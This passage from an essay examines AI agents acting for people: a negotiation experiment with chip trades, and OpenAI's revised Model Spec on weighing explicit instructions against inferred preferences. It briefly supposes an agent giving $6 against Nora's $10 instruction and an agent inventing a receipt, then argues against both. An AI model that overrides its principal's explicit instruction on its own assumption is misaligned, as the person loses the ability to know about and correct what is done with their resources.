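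Groups that could have the model act for them achieved about 8 percentage points more of the possible gains than groups without AI. The difference was significant before correcting for three comparisons (p = .033) but not after (p = .10). The groups without AI also came from an earlier study, so the researchers did not randomly assign people to play with or without AI.

When people could change the model's proposals, they went back to cautious trades that often swapped equal numbers of chips. The researchers link these trades partly to a fairness norm and think the changes made the proposals worse. But swapping equal numbers of chips may not benefit both people equally. Suppose Ann values red chips at 10 cents and green ones at 50, while Ben values red at 50 and green at 80. If Ann gives seven red chips for three green ones, she gains 80 cents and Ben gains $1.10. If she gives three red chips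 for three green ones, she gains $1.20 and Ben loses 90 cents.

The even swap looks fair only to someone who can't see what the chips are worth to each player, and the participants couldn't. They may have made their changes because they misjudged the chips' value, or because they cared about even trades for their own sake. A system that learned from the changes would have to assume one explanation or the other. Showing people what they gave up by making even swaps, and asking whether they wanted to keep making them, would provide evidence about which is right.

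### Instructions in OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI took a position on this question when it revised the Model Spec on October 29, 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models that take more consequential actions must understand people's intentions and values as well as their specific instructions. Under the new version, models should serve what people value and treat instructions as usually the clearest signal of it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, summarises the aim as understanding what people want instead of following their instructions word for word.

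According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), an article on a German trade site, OpenAI's Model Spec says that preferences a model infers from memories or past conversations may never override an explicit instruction of equal or higher rank. The model should also distinguish what a person said from what it concluded, and should not treat a single request as a standing preference. When something is unclear, sensitive or expensive, it should state its assumption or ask. For example, an agent that pays bills should check with its principal if a payee's bank details have changed. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) adds that a model may argue for one side if a user asks it to, but should not assume the user wants this just because it thinks they would like to hear it.

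The Spec also covers people who might change their minds. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage about a user who might later regret sending an angry email. The model can raise this and help the user reflect, but it should not act as if the user has already made the decision it predicts. If Nora told such a model to give $10 and it had a record that she usually gives $6, it could mention the difference, but it should give $10 unless she changed the instruction.

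The strongest reason for this policy is that we can't tell from behaviour alone whether a gap is an error or a second set of values. A model that gave $6 against Nora's instruction would be relying on an assumption she had never accepted, and she might not find out. If it follows her instruction, she knows what she told it to do and can correct it. The low rate of revision among Armantier's responders also supports the policy.

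The evidence gives less support to the idea that instructions are the clearest signal of what people value, because what people write depends on whether they are given a list, a dial or a preset, and on who might read it. Nora may have written $10 to look good. Her instruction can still determine what the agent should do, because the money is hers to give. But an agent that took it as proof of her generosity might give away too much in situations she had not mentioned.

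People's instructions can also be worse than their own behaviour, as many people's were in the die-roll experiments. The Spec's other values include honesty and minimising harm, so it doesn't leave everything to instructions. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. Mowshowitz complains that in many of the Spec's new examples, several principles support the same answer, so the examples offer little guidance for difficult cases.

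For example, a man who has always filed honest expense claims might tell his agent to "get back as much as possible". His instruction is explicit, but he has not said whether the agent may invent a receipt. Refusing to invent one wouldn't override anything he wrote, and his years of honest claims are better evidence of what he would want than the words "as much as possible".
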